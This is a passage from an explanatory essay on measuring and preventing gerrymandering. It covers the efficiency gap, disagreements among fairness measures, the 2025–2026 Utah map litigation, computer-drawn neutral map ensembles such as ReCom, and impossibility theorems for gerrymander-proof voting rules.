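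Differences in turnout can even reverse the sign of the efficiency gap, depending on the formula. Suppose A wins one district by 60 votes to 40 and loses another by 40 to 60. The gap is zero. If turnout in the second district doubles and the percentages stay the same, A wastes 90 votes and B wastes 60, so the gap is −10%. The short formula gives about +7% if it uses A's share of all the votes, now 46.7%, and zero if it uses A's average share across districts. DeFord and colleagues report that in several states turnout has been 25% or even 40% higher in the districts one party won than in those the other won. A law that adopts the efficiency gap therefore has to specify how to calculate it.

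Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon proved a different kind of limit in *An Impossibility Theorem for Gerrymandering* (2018). They considered three requirements for a method of drawing districts:

- The districts have roughly equal populations.
- Their shapes meet some minimum standard of compactness, based on a district's area and the length of its boundary.
- When the parties are nearly tied, the efficiency gap stays below 50% by some fixed margin.

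No method can guarantee all three for every arrangement of voters, however lenient the limits. For example, if the two parties' supporters are thoroughly mixed in every neighbourhood and A is slightly ahead, any reasonably compact district will contain nearly the same mixture as the whole state, so A wins every seat with barely half of the votes. Its seat share is then 50 points above one half and its vote share is almost one half, so the efficiency gap is close to 50%. Only long, twisting districts that pick out B's supporters could reduce the gap.

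No real state is mixed as evenly as that, but Massachusetts comes fairly close. According to a 2019 study that DeFord and colleagues cite, Republican voters there were spread so evenly in several recent elections that no combination of whole precincts would have produced even one Republican district. A strict limit on the efficiency gap could therefore reject a state's map because of where its people live. Stephanopoulos and McGhee's test would let such a state defend its map on those grounds, and the theorem suggests that any sensible test needs such a defence.

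### How often do the measures disagree?

Several studies have compared the measures, and their answers about which works best depend on the standard they use. Warrington tested fourteen measures, mainly on invented elections that he had classified in advance as fair or unfair, and concluded that his own measure, the declination, made the fewest mistakes. Katz and colleagues judged many of the same measures by whether they estimate partisan symmetry in seats, and approved only of partisan bias, which comes from the definition of that symmetry. Neither result is surprising, since each study used a standard close to the one behind the winning measure.

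Jeffrey Buzas and Warrington tried a less circular test in *Simulated Packing and Cracking*. They altered past election results by packing and cracking one party's voters, as a gerrymanderer would, and checked whether four measures registered the change. The efficiency gap always did, because winning an extra seat with the same votes changes it by a fixed amount. The declination did very well, and partisan bias and the mean-median difference did poorly. For example, redrawing Map 4 as Map 3 cracks the party's only district and takes away its only seat, yet the mean-median difference improves from −4 to zero.

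The largest comparison comes from Ramsay (2025), in *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'*, who works on a popular map-drawing website, Dave's Redistricting. He calculated eight measures for 4.62 million computer-drawn plans for Congress and both houses of the legislature in seven states, and recorded only which party each measure favoured. He sorted the measures into three families:

- *Partisan advantage* compares seats with an ideal share. It includes the efficiency gap and simple disproportionality, the difference between seat share and vote share.
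- *Packing and cracking* includes the declination, the mean-median difference and "lopsided outcomes", which compares the sizes of the two parties' average wins.
- *Partisan symmetry* includes partisan bias at the actual vote share and two measures of how far the seats-votes curve misses the centre.

The table gives the percentage of plans on which measures pointed to different parties. In the last two columns, the measures within each family agreed but the two families disagreed. A state's lean is how far its vote usually falls from an even split, in percentage points.

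| State | Lean | Within advantage | Within packing and cracking | Within symmetry | Advantage against packing and cracking | Advantage against symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 0.6 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Wisconsin | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Florida | 1.6 | 2.9 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| Michigan | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ohio | 3.6 | 0.7 | 70.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
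| Illinois | 8.2 | 71.7 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| New York | 14.8 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.6 |

In Illinois, most of the conflict is between proportionality and the efficiency gap. Democrats there often win more than a proportional share of seats but fewer than the efficiency gap's two-for-one bonus would give them. The result then favors Democrats under proportionality and Republicans under the efficiency gap.

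The conflict is deeper in New York, where Democrats would win about five more of the 26 seats under one congressional plan than their share of the vote would give them, but the plan favours Republicans by all three measures of packing and cracking. Both results are accurate, because New York has so many Democrats that a map can hardly avoid packing them, and many of their votes are wasted even though the party does very well. PlanScore has advised users to trust only the efficiency gap and the declination in states where one party dominates, but the declination is one of the measures by which this plan favours Republicans.

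These figures probably exaggerate the trouble a court would face. Ramsay counts a conflict whenever the signs differ, even if a measure is barely above or below zero. In his example of an Ohio plan, the mean-median difference favours Republicans by only 0.75 points. The plans were also generated by computer without the aim of helping either party, so many of them should score near zero, whereas a deliberate gerrymander in a closely divided state should usually score far from it. Still, a lawyer defending a map in Ohio, Illinois or New York will often be able to find a respectable measure that supports their case.

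### What happens when a measure becomes law?

A law can require fairness without specifying a measure, as Michigan's constitution does by banning districts that give a party a disproportionate advantage. This leaves room for dispute over which measures count, though in Michigan the choice may not matter much. In each of Ramsay's comparisons using Michigan plans, the measures disagreed about which party was favoured no more than about 2% of the time. The same wording in Ohio's constitution would leave much more room for choosing a convenient measure.

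Utah shows the danger of being specific. In 2018 its voters passed Proposition 4, which banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party and required the "best available" methods for checking them, including measures of partisan symmetry. The legislature repealed it in 2020 and then divided Salt Lake County, where the state's Democrats are concentrated, among all four congressional districts. In August 2025 a state judge, Dianna Gibson, ruled that the repeal had violated the voters' constitutional right to reform their government. She threw out the map, so the legislature had to draw another.

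On 6 October 2025 the Utah Legislature adopted a congressional map and a law, *S.B. 1011*, that defined partisan fairness for such maps. The law limited the mean-median difference to 2% and required partisan bias of exactly zero, so each party had to win two of the four seats in a hypothetical tied election. A third test compared the map with at least 4,000 computer-drawn plans, but in some cases only after discarding those that had failed the partisan bias test.

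The sponsor, Senator Brady Brammer, called these "objective measures", according to Deseret News (2025). He also argued that Gibson had invited lawmakers in the August ruling to clarify Proposition 4's general language, according to the Daily Herald's *Anti-gerrymandering plaintiffs allege lawmakers have violated the Utah Constitution again*. Democrats proposed two of the three tests, according to the Utah Senate's *Proposed Redistricting Standards Bill Now Include Three Tests* (2025). But the partisan bias test decided most cases. Duchin, one of DeFord's co-authors, told KUER (2025), a public radio station, that her group had used Utah as their example of "the state where it would be most crazy to try to use this idea".

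The groups that had challenged the old map also challenged the new law. *Ruling and Order* (Gibson, 2025) blocked it on 10 November after two days of expert testimony. The main evidence came from Jowei Chen, a political scientist who used a computer to draw 10,000 maps that followed Proposition 4's other rules, such as keeping counties and cities whole.

| Chen's maps | Drawn | Passed the partisan bias test |
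|---|---|---|
| One Democratic district | 9,993 | 5 |
| Four Republican districts | 7 | 6 |

Only six of the 10,000 maps met the limit on the mean-median difference. Chen's maps were much better for Democrats than DeFord and colleagues' set, in which 94% of the maps gave Republicans every seat. Maps in that earlier set didn't have to respect county lines, and its results were based on a single race in which the Democrat was a weak candidate.

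The pattern didn't depend on Chen's software. Sean Trende, an election analyst, worked for the legislature and drew its new congressional map. In one of his sets of 100,000 plans, 86% of the plans with four Republican districts passed the partisan bias test, compared with 11% of the plans with a Democratic district. Plans that split more counties and had less compact districts were also more likely to pass, because splitting Salt Lake County is the easiest way to spread Democrats over two districts.

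Jonathan Katz, the lead author of the symmetry paper central to much of this debate, also testified for the legislature. Gibson gave Katz's evidence little weight because he discussed the measures in general and hadn't studied how the law's tests would work in Utah. Under cross-examination, Katz agreed that no measure should have a sharp cut-off and that he had once declined to use the mean-median difference in a lopsided state. He and his co-authors had warned against this use of their theory in an appendix to their paper, writing that their model "seems empty" where one party is sure of a statewide majority and suggesting added protection for the minority party.

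The legislature's lawyers argued that Proposition 4 left the choice of tests to lawmakers, and that the challengers' maps favoured Democrats and failed at least one of the symmetry tests. Gibson decided that the tests weren't among the best available for Utah and would in practice require the favouritism voters had banned. She also noted that the legislature had applied the partisan bias test only to congressional maps. The maps for its own seats would all have failed that test because they favoured Republicans.

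Gibson then examined the new congressional map under Proposition 4. Trende had drawn it with party data visible on his screen. It was more Republican than over 99% of Chen's maps, and even its least Republican district was 56% Republican. She replaced it with a map from the challengers that kept Salt Lake County almost entirely in one district. She preferred to read several measures together, including the efficiency gap and the Republican share in the least Republican district, and to compare them with what neutral rules would produce. This approach gives a judge more discretion than a pass mark does, but it is harder for a map-maker to satisfy by adjusting a single number.

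No higher court has endorsed her reasoning. KUER's *Utah Supreme Court dismisses lawmakers’ appeal to stop the new congressional map* (2026) reports that the justices rejected the appeal in February because the legislature had filed it improperly, and didn't consider whether she was right. Days later, a federal panel also refused to block the map, partly because the election was too near, according to WTOP News' *Federal court rejects GOP-led Utah Legislature’s latest try to block House map* (2026).

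Republicans had held all four of Utah's seats. In November 2026, Democrat Ben McAdams won the new Salt Lake district and Republicans won the other three, as KPCW's *Election results certified for Utah blue wave* (2026) confirms. McAdams led by 72% to 25% in the early returns reported in Gehrke's *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress as McAdams cruises to victory* (2026). Under the mean-median difference, a margin that wide looks like packing. But Utah's Democrats usually get around 30% of the vote, and Gibson had found that they were too few and too concentrated to form a majority in more than one reasonably drawn district.

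## What would neutrally drawn districts have produced?

An election result can be skewed even if no one skewed the map, as Eguia's example of the three islands shows. To find out how much of a party's advantage comes from the map-maker, we need to know what would have happened if someone had drawn the state's districts under the same laws without caring who won.

### Bias without intent

Chen and Rodden (2013), in *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, studied Florida's 2000 presidential vote, which was almost exactly tied. George W. Bush still got more votes than Al Gore in 68% of the state's congressional districts. Gerrymandering may explain some of this, but Democrats were also much more concentrated than Republicans. Gore won over 80% of the vote in almost 800 precincts, the smallest areas for which officials report results, while Bush did so in only 80. The most Democratic precincts also tended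 to cluster in city centres, and most suburbs and rural areas were only moderately Republican.

Compact districts drawn in Florida without political data would still pack and crack Democrats, even if nobody intended it. A district that starts in central Miami would grow into neighbouring precincts that are just as Democratic, so Democrats would win it by a huge margin. A district that starts in a very Republican rural precinct would soon take in mixed suburbs and small towns, so Republicans would win it by less. Democrats in college towns and old railway towns such as Gainesville and Ocala are too few to carry a district of their own, so they would end up as losing minorities in rural ones.

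Chen and Rodden tested this argument by having a computer draw districts in several states using only population and location. The Republican advantage usually persisted, and it was largest where Democrats were most concentrated in cities. They also ran a version that ignored compactness, to check whether favoring compact districts was causing the bias.

A state can have both kinds of bias. Chen later told the Columbia Journalism Review that Florida was one of the most remarkable states for Republican gerrymandering, even after allowing for geography. Rodden and Weighill write in *Political geography and representation* that simulated maps of this kind were part of the evidence in a lawsuit that overturned Florida's congressional map in 2014.

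Rodden and Weighill found that in Pennsylvania, a city's effect on how many seats Democrats win depends on its size relative to the districts. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh are so large that neutral lines will probably create overwhelmingly Democratic congressional districts, while Erie and State College are too small to give Democrats a majority in one. Reading is about the right size for a comfortable Democratic seat in the state Senate, but the smaller state House districts there are lopsidedly Democratic. So smaller districts help Democrats in some places and hurt them in others. Rodden and Weighill tested district sizes from 55,000 to 4 million people, and at every size the neutral maps gave Democrats less than a proportional share of seats in close elections.

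### When no map can help

A minority party can also suffer because its voters are too evenly spread. Republicans in Massachusetts often get between 30% and 40% of the statewide vote, but by 2018 they hadn't won a seat in the US House since 1994. Duchin, Gladkova and colleagues (2018) asked in *Locating the representational baseline* whether any map could have given them one. They used 13 statewide elections from 2000 to 2016 and assumed nine districts made of whole towns or precincts. They ignored shape, so a district could consist of scattered places across the state.

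One can test whether a Republican district is possible by ranking the towns by Republican votes minus Democratic votes per resident, then adding them together from the top until the Republican majority disappears. If the collection has fewer people than a district needs, no Republican district is possible, because any larger collection would have to include less favourable towns. In 2000, Bush won 35% of the two-party vote in Massachusetts but carried only 31 of the 351 towns. The largest collection of towns with an overall Bush majority had 426,304 people, and a district needed about 705,000.

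Republicans were locked out in the same way in the Senate elections of 2000, 2002, 2006 and 2008. In 2006 their candidate won 31% of the vote but had a majority in only 9 of 2,166 precincts. For the two elections in 2000, the result applies only to districts made of whole towns, because the researchers had no precinct returns for that year.

The size of the Republican vote doesn't explain the result. Donald Trump won almost the same share of the vote in 2016 as George W. Bush had in 2000, but his support varied more from place to place. It was possible to choose a group of precincts with enough people for three districts and a Trump majority overall.

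Duchin and colleagues also found five elections, not all of them among those already mentioned, in which every possible plan had an efficiency gap of at least 11%. No map in those five elections could have met an 8% limit like the one Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed.

### Building a baseline

The ranking method can prove that an outcome is impossible, but it can't show which of the possible outcomes are normal. For that, analysts use an *ensemble*, a large sample of computer-drawn maps that follow a state's rules and ignore party. The method has four steps:

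1. Turn the legal requirements into constraints that a computer can check.
2. Generate thousands of maps that meet them, without using partisan data.
3. Add up the votes from a past election within each map's districts and count the seats.
4. See where the enacted map falls in the resulting distribution.

If the enacted map gives a party more seats than almost all of the neutrally drawn maps do, geography and the districting rules are unlikely to explain the difference. Judge Gibson relied on this kind of comparison in Utah.

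The first step requires judgement. Equal population is easy to check, but most states ask for compact districts without defining the term. *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019) measures compactness by counting the pairs of neighbouring precincts that the district lines separate. Compliance with the Voting Rights Act is even harder to check, because courts applied the Act by looking at local history and voting patterns as a whole. Analysts usually substitute a simpler rule, such as requiring as many districts with a substantial minority population as the previous map had.

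The second step is difficult because there are so many possible maps. Minnesota builds each state Senate district from two state House districts, and even if the House districts stay as they are, there are more than six quintillion ways to pair them. No computer can list every lawful map of a state, so researchers have to use a sample, and their conclusions depend on which maps their sampling method tends to draw. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon know of no theory that describes which maps are likely to come from methods like Chen and Rodden's, which build each map from scratch.

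### How ReCom draws maps

Their own algorithm, ReCom (short for "recombination"), changes an existing map again and again. It treats the state as a network, with a point for each precinct and a link between every two precincts that share a border. Each round works as follows:

- Choose two neighbouring districts and merge them.
- Draw a random *spanning tree* of the merged area, which is a set of links that connects all of its precincts without forming a loop.
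- Look for a link whose removal would leave two parts with nearly equal populations. If there isn't one, draw another tree.
- Cut that link, or choose one at random if several would work. The two parts are the new districts.

Cutting any link of a tree leaves two connected pieces, so the new districts are always connected. After thousands of rounds, the maps should depend little on the starting map.

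An older method, Flip, moves one precinct at a time across a district border. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon compared Flip with ReCom on a square grid of 10,000 precincts divided into ten districts. They placed a party with 40% of the vote along one side of the square, and then along an adjacent side. The second arrangement is the first turned by 90 degrees, so a good sample should give the same range of results for both. After a million steps, Flip's maps had mostly given the party four seats in one arrangement and none in the other, because Flip had never moved far from its starting map. ReCom's maps gave the party three to five seats in both arrangements after 10,000 steps.

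Among lawful maps, ReCom favours those with compact districts, because compact districts have more spanning trees. For example, eight precincts arranged in two rows of four can be split into two squares or two rows. The four precincts in each square form a loop, and removing any one of its four links leaves a spanning tree, so each square has four spanning trees. Each row has only one.

In *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions* (2022), Cannon, Duchin and colleagues modified ReCom so that a map's long-run probability is proportional to the product of its districts' spanning-tree counts. The original ReCom only approximates this distribution. Under the modified version, the two squares are 16 times as likely as the two rows, because each square has four spanning trees and each row has one. *Compact Redistricting Plans Have Many Spanning Trees* (2021) looks for a general mathematical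 explanation of the link between spanning trees and compactness.

Giving every map the same probability would produce a strange baseline, though it may sound more neutral. There are vastly more ways to draw long, winding borders than short ones, so nearly every map in the sample would look like an extreme gerrymander. ReCom's preference for shorter borders is also a choice, but it is closer to what the law requires.

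### What the comparisons found

Bangia, Graves and colleagues (2017), in *Redistricting*, generated over 24,000 congressional maps of North Carolina using criteria from proposed legislation. With the same votes, the number of Democrats elected varied drastically from map to map, but there was a clear range of expected results. The maps the state used in 2012 and 2016 were "highly atypical". The Supreme Court considered the 2016 map in *Rucho*, and the majority decided that federal judges couldn't say how much of an outlier is too much. State courts have been more receptive to this kind of evidence.

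*Free Elections in the Free State* (McWhorter and DeFord, 2025) uses ReCom to compare the enacted maps for New Hampshire's State Senate and five-member Executive Council with neutral maps. The state's voters often split their tickets. In 2020 they chose Joe Biden by 7 points and a Republican governor by more than 30, so a map's apparent effect depends heavily on which votes the analyst uses. The paper therefore repeats the comparison with eight elections. In close ones, the enacted maps gave Republicans more seats than the neutral maps typically did. With the presidential votes of 2016 and 2020, for example, Republicans would have kept a majority of the Senate although the Democrat won the state both times.

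In landslides, the Council map sometimes helped Democrats instead. It groups Hanover, Keene and Concord in a district so Democratic that the party would have carried it even on the 2020 votes for governor. That packing weakens Democrats in the other districts, which hurts them most when the statewide vote is close. The typical neutral map of the Council slightly favoured Democrats, so geography can't explain this disadvantage.

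Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, applied the method to the whole US House, using 5,000 neutral maps for each state with more than one district. Their algorithm, sequential Monte Carlo, builds many maps in parallel, one district at a time, instead of repeatedly changing one map. They found that the lines drawn after the 2020 census gave Republicans a total of 8.6 extra seats in some states and Democrats a total of 6.2 in others.

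Most of the partisan bias therefore cancelled out, but the actual district lines still made the House less responsive to voters. Only 34 districts were highly competitive, compared with about 50 on the neutral maps. An extra percentage point of the national vote brought a party 7.8 seats on average instead of 9.2.

*Some votes are more equal than others* (Schoof, 2026), a University of Groningen project, compared the maps used in November 2026 with neutral maps from the same research group. Both studies relied on the presidential votes of 2016 and 2020.

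| House maps | Seats gained by Republicans | Seats gained by Democrats | Net Republican gain | National vote Democrats need for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral maps (Kenny and colleagues) | – | – | – | 50.9% |
| Maps used in 2022 (Kenny and colleagues) | 8.6 | 6.2 | about 2.3 | 51.1% |
| Maps used in 2026 (Schoof) | 22 | 12 | 10 | 52.4% |

By these figures, both parties now gain much more from how districts are drawn than they did in 2022, and the gains no longer come close to cancelling out. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because Kenny and colleagues averaged each map's results over many possible elections, while Schoof counted the seats from one fixed set of votes. But the change is too large for the difference in method to fully explain, and it fits the redistricting of 2025 and 2026. A 52.4% share means a lead of 4.8 points, somewhat more than the four points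 Strength In Numbers estimated and much less than the Democrats' lead in November.

### How much depends on the baseline?

The two sets of Utah maps described earlier show how much baselines can differ. Nearly all of the plans by DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues gave Republicans every seat, while almost none of Chen's did. Someone defending an all-Republican map could have cited the first set as evidence that the map was ordinary.

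Kenny and colleagues measured the effect of particular rules by redrawing the neutral maps without them. Ohio requires map-makers to keep some large cities whole, which tends to pack Democrats into a few districts. Without the state's special rules on splitting cities and counties, the neutral maps were better for Democrats, and the estimated Republican gain from the enacted map rose by a quarter of a seat. The difference is small, but it shows how a party could hide part of its advantage by first passing redistricting rules that favour it. Every neutral map would then follow those rules, so the advantage they create would look like part of the baseline.

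In Alabama, the choice of rules for drawing the neutral maps even changed which party the enacted map appeared to favour. The enacted map had one district where Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. It leaned slightly Republican compared with neutral maps that also had one such district, and slightly Democratic compared with maps drawn without considering race, but neither difference was statistically significant. It looked most Republican when compared with maps that had two such districts.

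The choice between these baselines depends on what the law requires, so a computer can't make it. *Callais*, the 2026 ruling that weakened the Voting Rights Act, may have changed which one is right. Schoof's neutral maps follow the Act as courts applied it before the ruling, so if a state has since broken up a minority district, Schoof attributes the effect to the map-makers. Someone who accepts the ruling could say that this baseline is out of date, and would probably get a figure smaller than ten seats.

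Another reason for caution is that nobody has proved that the maps ReCom generates always quickly stop depending on the starting map, although they usually seem to. *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (Gold, 2026) constructs maps of three districts on which the reversible version of the algorithm gets stuck. Whichever two neighbouring districts it merges, the combined area consists of two large blocks joined by a long corridor two precincts wide, with a third block attached to the middle of the corridor by a single precinct.

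No block is big enough to form a district without part of another. The third block can't be divided either, because it has only one entrance. Any equal split must therefore divide one of the other two blocks and send both new districts side by side along the corridor, each one precinct wide. That works only if the spanning tree has almost no links across the corridor, and a random tree nearly always has several. If the corridor is 2m + 1 precincts long, the chance that a random tree allows an equal split is at most

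2 × (8/9)^(m/2), for even m.

That is about 0.6% for a corridor 201 precincts long and less than one in 65,000 for a corridor 401 precincts long. The expected waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the map.

Gold's result concerns the worst case, and no real state looks like these maps. But it means analysts have to check whether a long run is a good sample. McWhorter and DeFord started separate runs from ten computer-drawn maps and from the enacted map, and measured how closely the results agreed. If a run had got stuck near its starting point, its results would probably have differed from the others.

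An unusual map doesn't prove partisan intent. Michigan's independent commission drew a map that favoured Democrats compared with the neutral ones, and Iowa's nonpartisan process produced one that favoured Republicans. Michigan's constitution requires partisan fairness, which Kenny and colleagues left out of the constraints on their neutral maps, partly because it wasn't clear which measure to use. The commission's map may differ from the neutral ones because the commission was following that requirement.

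### Neutral process and fair outcome

A map can be typical of its ensemble and still treat the parties unequally. On the neutral maps of the whole House, for example, Democrats would need 50.9% of the national vote to win a majority. Rodden and Weighill found that in Pennsylvania, reforms concerned only with the process would typically leave Democrats well short of a proportional share of seats, even when they won most of the votes.

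An outlier test catches extreme gerrymanders, but it also lets a party choose the most favorable map within an ensemble's normal range every time, which a truly neutral process wouldn't do. The Texas plans that DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues drew usually gave Republicans between 22 and 27 seats, so a legislature that deliberately chose a 27-seat map could say that the map fell within the normal range.

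Supporters of neutral line-drawing can accept both points and still say that a court should object only to what the map-maker added. Ensembles are the best available evidence of what that was. But the baseline depends both on where people live and on rules that legislators can change: one member per district, the size of the districts, and the preference for compact shapes and whole counties. Calling a result neutral therefore only means that nobody used party data in applying the existing rules.

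If we care about outcomes, we could ask map-makers to choose the fairest map from the neutral ensemble. In many states that would reduce the bias without strange-looking districts. In Massachusetts it would have made no difference in some elections, because no available map gave Republicans a seat. Which map counts as fairest would also depend on the measure used, as the Utah paradox showed.

The advantage that a neutral process gives one party can also change as voters move or change their minds. Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, drew neutral maps under the rules that followed the 2010 and 2020 censuses. In a tied national election, geography and the rules would have given Republicans 14.3 extra House seats on the first set of maps and 9.8 on the second, a drop of almost a third. Democrats had lost ground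 in midwestern states such as Ohio and Michigan but gained more in Texas, California and Arizona.

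## Can a rule or a procedure stop grouping from deciding the outcome?

Even on a neutral map, the result depends on where the lines fall. A gerrymander-proof rule would give the same result however we group people.

Suppose 100 people choose between X and Y, and 60 of them prefer X.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y voters | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 40 |
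| X voters | 9 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 60 |
| Winner | Y | Y | Y | X | X | Y, by three groups to two |

If each group reports only its winner, Y wins with 40% of the votes. If each group reports the percentage of its members who support Y, the reports are 55%, 55%, 55%, 20% and 15%, which average 40%. Any other division of the same people also gives 40%, as long as each group's percentage is weighted by its size. Without that weighting, a group of 10 people with 80% for Y and a group of 90 with 30% would average 55%, although only 35 of the 100 people support Y.

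Averaging works because each group's report includes its margin. Majority rule can still decide the matter at the end, and X wins because Y has only 40%. Election officials do the same thing when they add up precinct totals in a race for governor. It is harder to say whether any rule can be gerrymander-proof when each group has to report a single choice.

### Rules that pick a winner

Chambers (2008), in *Consistent representative democracy*, defined the requirement precisely and called it representative consistency. A voting rule first picks a choice within each district. Everyone in the district is then counted as having voted for that choice, and the same rule is applied to these new votes. The result must always match what the rule gives when applied directly to the original votes. Majority rule fails in the example because all 60 members of the first three groups are counted as Y voters.

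Chambers added anonymity and unanimity, which requires an option to win if everyone votes for it. When the number of options is finite, the only rules that meet all three conditions are those he called partial priority rules, which let each voter veto certain options. With two options, one has priority and wins if anybody votes for it, so X could beat Y with one vote out of 100. District lines make no difference, because the lone X voter's district chooses X wherever she lives, and X then wins the second stage too. Similarly, a single juror can block a conviction when the jury must be unanimous to convict.

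In *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (2009), Chambers allowed a vote between X and Y to have other outcomes, such as a compromise or a lottery. If a rule is unanimous, anonymous and gerrymander-proof, then whenever X and Y each get at least one vote, the outcome can depend only on the proportion of people voting for each. Across these elections, the outcome is either the same at every proportion or different at every proportion.

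The proof in Chambers's 2005 working paper of the same title is long, but a numerical example conveys the idea. Suppose the outcome is Z whether 4 or 5 out of 10 people vote for X.

1. If two districts both choose Z, unanimity makes Z the choice of the two together. Combining copies of the two electorates therefore gives Z at every proportion between 40% and 50%.
2. Now add two X voters to each electorate. X has 6 votes out of 12 in one and 7 out of 12 in the other. The outcomes must still match, because representative consistency lets us replace the original ten votes with ten votes for Z in both cases.
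3. Six out of 12 is 50%, where the outcome is Z. So the outcome is also Z at 7 out of 12, or about 58%.
4. Repeating the step with 40% and 58% reaches about 71%, and further rounds come as close to 100% as we like. Adding Y voters instead extends the range down towards zero.

So if any two proportions lead to the same outcome, they all do. A rule with only two possible outcomes, X and Y, must produce the same outcome for at least two proportions, so the same option wins every contested vote.

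Chambers assumed that every district uses the same rule, that the rule works for an electorate of any size, and that a district's choice counts in proportion to its population. Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, dropped these assumptions. In their model, districts can use different rules, the numbers of voters and districts are fixed, and the final stage depends only on who won each district. The gerrymander-proof rules this allows are hardly better. If every district respects unanimity, either the votes never affect the winner or any single voter can overturn an otherwise unanimous result. With two candidates, rules of the second kind all depend on whether one candidate gets every vote. Some are perverse, such as a rule that elects X only if everyone votes for Y.

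They also tried a weaker condition, which requires only that a district with one voter choose that voter's candidate. This admits one more family, which they call parity rules. Under one such rule, X wins a district if it gets an odd number of votes there, and wins the election if it wins an odd number of districts. In the table above, X has an odd number of votes in four groups, so it loses. It would also lose if we pooled its votes, because 60 is even. If one X voter switched to Y, X would win.

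The proofs rely on moving voters between districts of any size, including districts with a single voter, which modern law wouldn't allow. A rule might therefore still be safe from every gerrymander that keeps populations equal. Bervoets and Merlin report that their two-candidate result still holds if every district has exactly two voters, and they conjecture that requiring equal sizes wouldn't change the results in general. In a follow-up, *On Avoiding Vote Swapping*, they studied pairs of voters in different districts who agree to exchange votes, which leaves every district's size unchanged. They again found that only rules giving unreasonable power to voters or candidates are immune.

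Asking people to rank the options doesn't help either. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, requires a group's ranking to be anonymous, neutral and representative consistent, and to place one option above another whenever every member does. With two options, the only rule that meets these conditions declares a tie unless everyone agrees. With four or more options and an unlimited pool of potential voters, no rule meets them all.

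### Which averages are gerrymander-proof?

The outlook is better when the result can be a number, such as a budget or a speed limit. A group can then report a value between its members' values. A theorem that Kolmogorov and Nagumo published in 1930 identifies the averages that work. It asks for five things:

- If everyone gives the same value, that value is the result.
- It doesn't matter who gives which value.
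- Replacing the members of any subgroup with that many copies of the subgroup's own average leaves the result unchanged.
- Small changes in the values produce only small changes in the result.
- Raising anyone's value raises the result.

A rule meets all five exactly when it is a *quasi-arithmetic mean*, which has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g⁻¹( [g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)] / n )

for some continuous and strictly increasing function g. In words, we convert each value with g, take the ordinary average and convert back. If g(x) = x, this is the ordinary average, and if g is the logarithm, it is the geometric mean.

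These rules are gerrymander-proof, which is easy to check. If k people have the average M, then by definition g(M) is the average of their converted values, so replacing each person's value with M leaves the sum of the converted values unchanged. For example, the geometric mean of 2, 8 and 32 is 8. Grouping the first two people replaces each of their values with their geometric mean, 4, and the geometric mean of 4, 4 and 32 is also 8. Proving that no other rule meets the five conditions is harder, and Chambers relies on the mathematical literature for that proof.

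Using the median does not stop grouping from deciding the outcome. If five people give the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the median is 30. If the people who said 10, 20 and 50 form a group and each counts as the group's median, three of the five people now count as 20, so the overall median becomes 20. Grouping the people who said 10, 40 and 50 would make it 40. The first example was also a failure of the median, because majority rule is the same as the median when the only values are 0 and 1.

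A gerrymander-proof average can still be unfair. Suppose a vote for Y counts as 1, a vote for X counts as 0, and g(x) = x². With 40% support for Y, the result is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63, which is closer to Y than to X. If the two sides exchanged supporters, the result would be about 0.77, whereas equal treatment would require 0.37. The formula favours Y wherever the lines are drawn. Partisan fairness therefore also requires neutrality, which the ordinary average satisfies.

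Chambers showed that, with a suitable choice of g, a quasi-arithmetic mean can come as close as we like to majority rule, as long as the number of voters is limited. In one version, g rises from 0 to 0.49 as x goes from 0 to 0.01, stays almost flat until x reaches 0.99, and then rises from 0.50 to 1. The resulting mean is the probability that Y wins a lottery.

In the example with five groups, the first three would each report a probability of about 0.991, and the others would report 0.004 and 0.003. The combined probability is only 0.008, so X almost certainly wins even though three groups favor Y. If we rounded the reports to 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, we would lose the information about margins that the decimal places contain. The combined probability would rise to 0.992, and Y would almost certainly win.

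It would be hard to build a legislature around this result. Chambers points out that a district would need a representative who was willing to vote by lottery, and suggests sending someone who doesn't care which side wins. The method also fails with three or more options. If more support for an option must never reduce its share of the result, whatever happens to support for the others, the ordinary average is the only rule left.

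### What averaging costs

Averaging people's scores only makes sense if the scores are on a common scale. We could create one by scoring each person's favourite option 1 and least favourite 0. Suppose Ann prefers X, Ben is indifferent and scores both options 0, and Cal prefers Y. The totals are tied. But if Ann and Ben form a group, their joint preference is for X, and rescaling it gives X a score of 1. That score counts for both members, so X beats Y by two to one.

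After rescaling, the group's score no longer showed that only half of the group cared. If the group had reported an average score of ½ for X, the result would still have been a tie. Using the average requires a unit of preference to mean the same for a group as for a person, and for Ann as for Cal. Mori proved that without such comparisons, no rule meets his conditions when there are at least three options, even if it uses information about how strongly people prefer each option.

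Averages also reward exaggeration. Suppose four people want to spend 50 on a project and a fifth wants to spend 60. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 52. But if the fifth person says 100, the average rises to 60, the amount she wanted. A median would have stayed at 50 whatever she said, but medians are open to gerrymandering, which averages resist.

Some rules avoid both problems by giving up the requirement that raising anyone's value must raise the result. Chambers discusses *target rules*, which fix a target in advance and choose the value closest to it within the range of the votes. If the target is 50 and everyone asks for more, the lowest request wins. If some ask for more and others for less, the result is 50. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a more extreme request can't pull the result towards the person who makes it. But if 99 people want 80 and one wants 50, the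 result is 50, so one voter can again veto any move away from the target. The rule also leaves open who should choose the target.
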